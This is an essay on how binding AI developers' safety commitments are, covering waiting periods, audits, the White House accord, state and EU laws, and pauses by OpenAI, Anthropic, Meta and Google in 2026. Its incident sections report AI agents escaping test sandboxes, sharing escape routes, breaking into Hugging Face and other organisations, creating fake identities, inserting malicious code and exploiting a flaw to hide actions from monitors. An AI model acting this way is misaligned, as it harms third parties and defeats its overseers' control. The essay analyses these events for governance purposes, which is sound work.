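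Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that outsiders would struggle to know whether the company had kept its promise. Both criticisms are fair. Even an honest company could get this wrong, because researchers who want to use the best model will find safety reasons to use it, and some of those reasons will be good. A public record of the exempt projects would help, as would barring their results from capability research until the wait ended, although researchers who had read the results would still remember them.

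The AI Futures compute proposal avoids the classification problem by requiring companies to publish the code and outputs of the protected safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would have to share the results with its competitors. This discourages misuse, and auditors could enforce the rule without judging anyone's motives. But if a company did publish a discovery that made models more capable, every developer could use it, including foreign ones. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish, such as new ways around a model's safeguards, so someone would have to decide which exceptions to allow.

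### A rival that does not wait

If only one company waits, the public gains no more time than that company's lead over the next one. For example, if a rival is ten days behind and does not wait, full automation of AI research will arrive at most ten days later than it otherwise would, however long the leader waits. In November, OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one index of capabilities, according to *AI #195*, on thezvi. If the companies' unreleased models are as close, Anthropic's 14-day wait will hardly delay the industry. It may still reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models, and it will show whether a waiting period works. Lifland values the experiment partly as practice.

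How far Anthropic would fall behind by waiting alone depends, as before, on how much each new model speeds up research. If each one makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back by about three days per model, which it can easily absorb. A 90-day wait would set it back 18 days per model, or 45 days if each new model doubled the speed. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that the US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a few such waits in a row could use up a typical lead. Häggström would have the company accept that loss, but Amodei is willing to wait 60 to 90 days only if his competitors have to as well.

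Chinese developers are the harder case, because a US law would not bind them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are about six to seven months behind US developers. If Chinese developers used their own best models immediately, a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave US companies doing research with models three to five months ahead of the Chinese ones. A nine-month wait would put the US companies' research models two to three months behind. That is a serious argument against a nine-month wait without an agreement with China, but it is not decisive, because Chinese developers have fewer chips and would have less to copy if US progress slowed.

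ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow US developers so closely, and concludes that limits on US research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than that share suggests. But for the same reason, a cap on compute slows progress less than its size suggests.

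Releasing finished models to the public later would better protect the lead over Chinese developers, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. But it would not limit the pace of development, since companies would keep improving their models internally.

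## What makes a rule binding

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period will last only as long as Anthropic wants it to. The company chose the length, decides which models and which research the wait covers, and would pay no fine for ending it early. A rule is binding if its subject cannot drop or reinterpret it at will without a real cost. How binding it is depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who can change the rule?
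- Who judges whether it applies?
- Who can see a breach?
- What does a breach cost?

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Who judges whether it applies | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company | Its staff | Reputation, and perhaps some staff |
| Public pledge by several companies | The signatories together, though any of them can walk away | Each company for itself | Its staff | Reputation, and the other signatories' trust |
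| Audited commitment | The company | The company, but an evaluator can disagree in public | The evaluator, within the agreed access | An embarrassing report |
| Statute | The legislature | A regulator or court | Officials, whistleblowers and readers of compulsory disclosures | Fines, lawsuits, sometimes an order to withdraw a model |

A weak answer to one question can cancel a strong answer to another. If breaking a rule is worth G to a company, the chance of getting caught is p and the penalty is F, the rule deters a company that cares only about money when

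p × F > G.

As an invented example, suppose a three-month delay would cost a developer $300 million, and the developer has a 30% chance of getting caught if it skips the delay. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. If inspectors raised the chance of getting caught to 90%, a penalty of about $333 million would be enough. No penalty would work, however, if the developer could lawfully rewrite the rule before skipping the delay.

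### How well companies have kept voluntary promises

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a promise that Anthropic changed before having to keep it. In September 2023, the company promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, including tests to give early warning. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic did not flag the removal of the original promise in its main list of changes, but did discuss it in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

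Anthropic therefore broke no rule in force at the time, and the new structure may have been an improvement. But people who had relied on the 2023 promise had to read a marked-up PDF to learn that they were getting less than they expected.

A pledge by several companies is harder to rewrite, because none of them can change the text alone, but it is still easy to neglect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises first made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

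*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies had promised in twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

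Those low scores are measured against a standard from industries with decades of practice, so a fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best practices across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best practices together would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Appointing an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough, which suggests that much of the weakness is a matter of choice.

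Stelling and colleagues' standard includes a promise to halt development or deployment if a company cannot put the required controls in place. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An outsider could hardly show that a company had broken promises this vague, because almost any decision would be consistent with them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for others to hold companies to account.

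Neither set of scores measures restraint. Wang and colleagues could credit only what companies disclosed, so a company that didn't disclose its excellent security would score the same as one with none. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. A company with a vague framework might have cancelled more dangerous training runs than one with a detailed framework. The scores also become outdated quickly. Anthropic earned its 34% before it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

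To measure restraint, a researcher would need a list of the training runs and releases a company had considered, with the reasons it went ahead or held back. Only someone inside the company can get that list.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer embed a permanent team of outside evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, these evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

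Anthropic agreed terms with METR in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public but may not reveal what was redacted.

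Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR's earlier work shows how much the terms can vary. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and to redact anything in it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed only some wording and details of method after hearing Anthropic's comments. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its reasoning but little of the evidence behind it.

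METR had much deeper access for the eleven-week study of AI research it published in November, but the redactions were also much heavier. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on it, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that the study began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it, so it is not yet evidence of how that programme will work.

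The study does show what outsiders miss. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. METR could rule that out because it had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it stressed that the figure was very uncertain. It also saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

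Preparing for outside review can also uncover incidents before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran a wider scan over about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Because Anthropic did not know about the January incident, a rule that depended on developers to report their own breaches would have failed for seven months, even though the company was honest.

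Evaluators have less influence over who judges whether a rule applies. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Her opinion does not oblige Anthropic to act, because under the policy the company's own analysis determines whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish that analysis.

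Evaluators may also lack independence. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but companies give it access and free use of their models. An evaluator that criticised a company too harshly might lose that access, and the company could find a more lenient one. A government could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators itself, or by requiring companies to explain why they dismiss one.

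### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is one page long and describes four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
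2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too; and
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The third layer spreads an idea that Anthropic had adopted on its own, and the fourth gives particular directors a responsibility they would find awkward to deny later. But each company picks its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, so "working as intended" may mean something different at each one. None of the four layers requires a company to stop a training run or withhold a model.

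The accord is also easy to leave or avoid. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing. The accord's main long-term value may be as a draft of later laws or regulations. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its text as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Companies that have signed it will find it harder to call the same steps impractical.

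### What the law requires before a developer scales

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal deployment as well as release. A developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers. It does not let officials stop training, internal deployment or release.

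Under SB 53, the legislature controls the duty to have a framework, but the developer controls what the framework contains. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can lawfully weaken its promise to pause as long as it explains why. It can also promise little in the first place, which leaves little to violate. A $1 million fine is also small, since a company at the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers takes in that much in about 18 hours.

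New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, the only part that could have stopped a release. The act now mostly requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Transparency makes breaches easier to see, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to halt a model.

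The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to reduce the risk from a general-purpose model, restrict its availability, or withdraw it from the European market if the Commission has serious and well-founded concerns about the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Because the withdrawal power applies only to the European market, it would do little about a model that a company in California trained and used only on its own premises.

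The Act's code of practice covers decisions made during development. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. They also commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to the third condition of an avoidance-first rule, that the remaining risk be acceptable. But the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it never has to show that existing models are inadequate.

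The US federal government has shown that it can halt access to a model without an AI statute. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, and Anthropic had to suspend access to both. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month and that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved US organisations. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order creating a review of frontier models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes as voluntary. Companies could therefore decline the safety review designed for AI, but Anthropic had to comply with an order under a law written to control exports.

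### Proposals for a federal power to block

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that a federal agency be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. Outside testers would check models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Decoder reports that the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

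Amodei's essay of 30 November moved the checks earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, independent tests backed by a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further.

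An agency with the power to block an unsafe model may not be able to block a training run, because there is no model to test before the run. It could stop the run only if the law let it reject the risk assessment, or refuse the run because the previous model had failed to meet a threshold. The law's drafters would have to state this power explicitly. Otherwise, a company could argue that it was free to start once it had filed its assessment.

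Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability matters here because it does not require anyone to foresee the particular danger. But courts act after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams reports, and Casar promoted it on the day Amodei's essay appeared. A permanent ban is stricter than an avoidance-first rule because no evidence of safety or need could lift it.

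Either proposal would face the same obstacles in Congress. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that after the November elections the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported an AI bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that would be hard at today's level of concern, although polls show that four in five Americans favour keeping safety rules even if they slow development.

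He expects more from narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. One suggestion that would directly affect scaling is that Congress could require companies to secure their model weights against theft by China before they train more powerful models. Both parties dislike the theft, so Congress might pass this condition on training as a security measure even though it would reject it as a pause.

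### The case against binding in advance

People writing rules today know less about AI than the people who will later have to follow them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, while the research needed to support good ones could take decades. He proposes that companies adopt rough commitments early, try them, and keep revising them, as they do with products. On this view, it is acceptable that companies often rewrite their frameworks, and critics should ask whether they revise often enough and eventually answer the questions they have left open.

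Karnofsky's argument for changing rules is strong for details such as which tests to run. A law that had fixed the tests of 2024 would now require developers to run tests that every new model passes. Schuett and colleagues also warn that rigid rules can lead companies to tick boxes. But Karnofsky's argument does not show that the company a rule restrains should be the one to change it. Customers leave if a company makes its product worse, and nobody exerts the same pressure when it weakens its safety framework. A company under commercial strain will find more reasons to loosen its rules than to tighten them.

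A drafter can let a company revise its framework as it learns from experience and still limit the temptation to loosen the rules to fit its current model. For example, the company could tighten the framework at once, but any loosening would take effect only after 90 days and would never apply to a model already in training. An emergency exception would need the approval of someone outside the company.

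*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes another way to keep rules from going out of date, which is to regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, as US law does with banks and insurers. A law that applies to models above some amount of training compute soon covers the wrong models, because much of what a system can do now comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A law that applies to companies could cover research methods, security and internal use without having to define where one model ends and the next begins. It would not cover a small company that built something dangerous cheaply, or someone who stole a copy of a model's weights.

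Opponents of binding rules also worry that incumbents would write them. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that companies with large legal teams can shape the rules aimed at them and shut out everyone else. Anthropic's proposal partly answers this objection, since a start-up below its revenue and spending limits would have no new duties, but a start-up that outgrew those limits would be at a disadvantage. If compliance cost $25 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 5% of the revenue of a company that had just reached $500 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion. Duties that grow gradually with a company's size would reduce this disadvantage.

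Capture can also make rules too weak. Frontier companies know more about their models than any official, and they would supply most of the expertise for new standards. An avoidance-first rule is especially vulnerable because the important judgements, such as whether an older model would be good enough, depend on evidence that the applicant holds. Voluntary rules have the same problem, since the companies write them entirely themselves. The practical remedy is to pay for officials and evaluators who can contradict the companies, which is why Schuett and colleagues want governments to build that capacity urgently.

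Le Pogam complains more sharply that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. A government with the power to block models could use it to punish a company that criticised it, or to favour one that had donated to a campaign it supported. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make this danger a test for any policy. They would avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies, and they are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worth the risk of bad regulation.

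The usual protections are written reasons, narrow grounds for refusal, and appeal to a court. They work fairly well when an agency has to issue an order to stop something, but less well under an avoidance-first rule, where an agency could block a company by never replying to its application. A deadline after which the company may go ahead would prevent that, but it would make scaling the default again whenever the agency was slow or short of staff. A better compromise is a deadline after which a court or an independent panel decides, with the burden of proof still on the developer. This would be slower and more expensive, and judges would need access to secret technical evidence.

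Officials can abuse their powers even without a dedicated law, as the export controls of June 2026 suggest. Officials who want to stop a model will use whatever powers they have, and those powers may not require a safety test or a public explanation. A statute with clear grounds for refusal could protect developers better than they are now if Congress writes it well, but a badly written one would be harder to repeal than an executive order.

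## What developers did when restraint was costly

Few laws in force in 2026 could stop a developer from training or using a model, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back work during the year. A rule can be credited with this restraint only if it already existed, its trigger had occurred, and the company did what it required. Other motives may explain a delay just as well, and some delays were short enough to do the company little harm.

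### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but some found ways to reach the internet and shared them on a message board they had improvised. Other agents used these tips to attack more of OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had overloaded one server by 4 July, causing it to fail. The company opened a security incident the next day, blocked one of the agents' routes, and removed exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, and then resumed the tests.

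Later that month, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI does not appear to have had a published rule that would have kept the tests shut down after 5 July. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If stopping had been the default, someone would have had to explain the message board before the tests restarted. That would probably have taken days, and this short delay might have prevented the most serious incident of the year.

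After the attack, OpenAI held back several kinds of work, which it described on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

- It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
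- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested on a smaller scale. It restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of model capability but does not specify what the company must do when containment fails, so it did not clearly require any of these measures. The attack was reason enough to take them, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and OpenAI's own research systems. Continuing to train in its own compromised systems would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its business.

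### GPT-6 Astra

The best example of a rule that worked is OpenAI's treatment of Astra, a model that took no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Its framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI applied that requirement before it was sure Astra was one. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. By 18 August, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

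OpenAI therefore roughly followed its rule, which required it to add safeguards rather than halt. But it worked out the detailed security requirements as it went along, so outsiders could not have known in advance how much work those requirements would stop. The Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI a strong reason to tighten its security, whatever its framework required.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Anthropic had already delayed the general release of a model called Mythos for similar reasons, but OpenAI also slowed development.

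On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical and argued that its safeguards were good enough for release. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Further filters might catch some of the requests that Astra did not refuse.

OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. The test gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had focused on training Astra to respect security restrictions, and the test measured the kind of failure the company had just experienced. Astra may also have recognised some of the tests.

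AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders.

OpenAI argues for building such models so that defenders can find security flaws before attackers do. Under an avoidance-first rule, that argument could have justified giving Astra to defenders if OpenAI had shown that Sol was not good enough for them, but it would not have justified selling Astra to everyone else for ordinary work. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to show only that its safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI itself decided that they were.

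### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the time to have teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says none of these routes would have let agents easily reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. It repaired the flaws and resumed work on 1 October, but did not publish its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*,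 until 23 October.

Outsiders had not verified some of OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported on 22 October that a review they carried out earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

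Under monitoring rules OpenAI had introduced in August, staff should pause an activity if they could not quickly dismiss an alarm about it. But OpenAI paused far more than the activity that had gone wrong. The pause was already under way when it published stricter guidelines on 28 September, under which a newly discovered flaw could stop every affected run.

OpenAI still launched products despite the pause. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, the company unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, two days after the incident.

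Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. If it was as capable as Astra, the Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards against unauthorised actions before release, so OpenAI probably could not have released it without breaking its own rule. It is unclear whether OpenAI shelved the release because of the framework, since a model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product. The decision may have been expensive, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and would earn nothing from a public release.

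### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic had promised less than OpenAI about stopping, but it reacted to its own incidents in much the same way. In late July, it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for these tests, and in one case the environment was misconfigured. The UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs that month, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the models' actions included attempts to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project.

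On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) describes the second measure, which did not cover all training, as a pause in the training of unreleased models.

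Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work, which resembles an avoidance-first rule on a small scale. However, Anthropic set the criteria after the incidents, and its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required a pause since February.

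### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's longest delay came earlier in the year. Amodei says the company first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. In October he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted by Constantin, 2026, in *I take responsibility*).

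Anthropic's main published thresholds concerned AI research and chemical and biological weapons, so they probably did not require it to hold Mythos back over the risk of cyberattacks. Amodei listed the decision on Mythos among nine sacrifices while defending the company against a critic. His list is useful evidence of what Anthropic gave up, but it leaves out decisions where the company chose not to make a sacrifice. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. Restricted access was also not fully secure. Freedom Bunker reports that a group on the chat platform Discord got into Mythos Preview on the first day.

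According to The Next Web, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public on 1 June, published a paper on 5 June calling for a coordinated slowdown, and released a new model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and it immediately topped the major benchmarks. The release was consistent with Anthropic's reason for waiting, since the safeguards had improved. But the company was also preparing to persuade investors of its value, and it had warned in the paper that AI could improve itself faster than society could manage.

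### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before it trained the next generation. He added that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

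Anthropic's published thresholds do not appear to have required the delay. Its promise to delay when clearly ahead applies only after it crosses the threshold for automated research, which it had not announced doing. Even if Cotra, of METR, was right that Anthropic had crossed that threshold, it probably lacked the clear lead that the promise also requires. The delay therefore followed a standard that Anthropic had only recently set for itself.

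Before Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic had disclosed in its late-October share prospectus that it had postponed a pretraining run by more than a month to better protect its model weights against theft, according to Freedom Bunker. That makes it less likely that Anthropic invented a safety reason in November for a run that had fallen behind schedule. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so the document is better evidence than an essay. But model weights are also a company's most valuable property, so investors would want them protected from theft whatever they thought about catastrophic risk.

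Some readers doubt that Anthropic gave up much. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and computing power to train them further, as part of its normal cycle. This is plausible, because the company had recently finished training three unreleased models. A second commenter replies that a fake delay would be an egregious deception and that someone at the company would probably expose it. An employee might well expose an outright lie, but there would be no lie to expose if the delay was real and happened to suit Anthropic's schedule.

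Anthropic's staff moves are better evidence that it gave something up by delaying. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already gone to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run models. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The reassigned staff can't improve capabilities in the meantime, however Anthropic uses its chips.

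Amodei announced two other restrictions in the same essay, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse-detection programs were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, while the hold on releases will last until misuse detection improves.

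The hold on releases either began late or did not cover everything. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models to date, on 9 November and restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had kept releasing models in recent months. The limit on internal use may matter more, because the model might otherwise have helped to build its successor.

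### Google and Meta

Google faced the same competition as OpenAI and Anthropic in the same months. CyberScoop includes it among the companies whose models escaped internal test environments over the summer, but Google does not appear to have announced a halt as the other two did. Business Today reported that Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

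In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had spoken of "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and the head of Google DeepMind had welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace. Google may have delayed models without telling anyone or judged that its safeguards were good enough. But publicly, its leaders expressed concern while the company kept releasing models.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said developers should police themselves without asking anyone's permission. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns as evidence that a company could do this. Meta had also reported that its models escaped isolation in tests, so an incident may have contributed to the delay. A company's views on regulation are therefore a poor predictor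 of whether it will hold back a particular model.

### Which decisions a rule required

The table sorts the decisions by the main reason for each one on the public record.

| Main reason | Decision in 2026 | What the developer deferred | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule | OpenAI adds safeguards for Astra (August) | Astra work below the new security standard, and the release | The rollout began 27 days after the first warning |
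| Earlier rule, probably | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Public release planned for October | No known end date |
| Incident | OpenAI responds to the Hugging Face attack (July and August) | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for most; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Incident | Anthropic responds to its models' break-ins (summer) | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
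| Incident | OpenAI responds to a model's internet access (September) | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Company's discretion | Anthropic holds back Mythos (February to June) | General release | About four months |
| Company's discretion | Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | Its next pretraining run | At least six weeks |
| Company's discretion | Anthropic holds new frontier models (autumn) | General release, and full internal use of one model | Until misuse detection improves, for general release |
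| Company's discretion | Meta delays a Muse model | Launch | Unclear |
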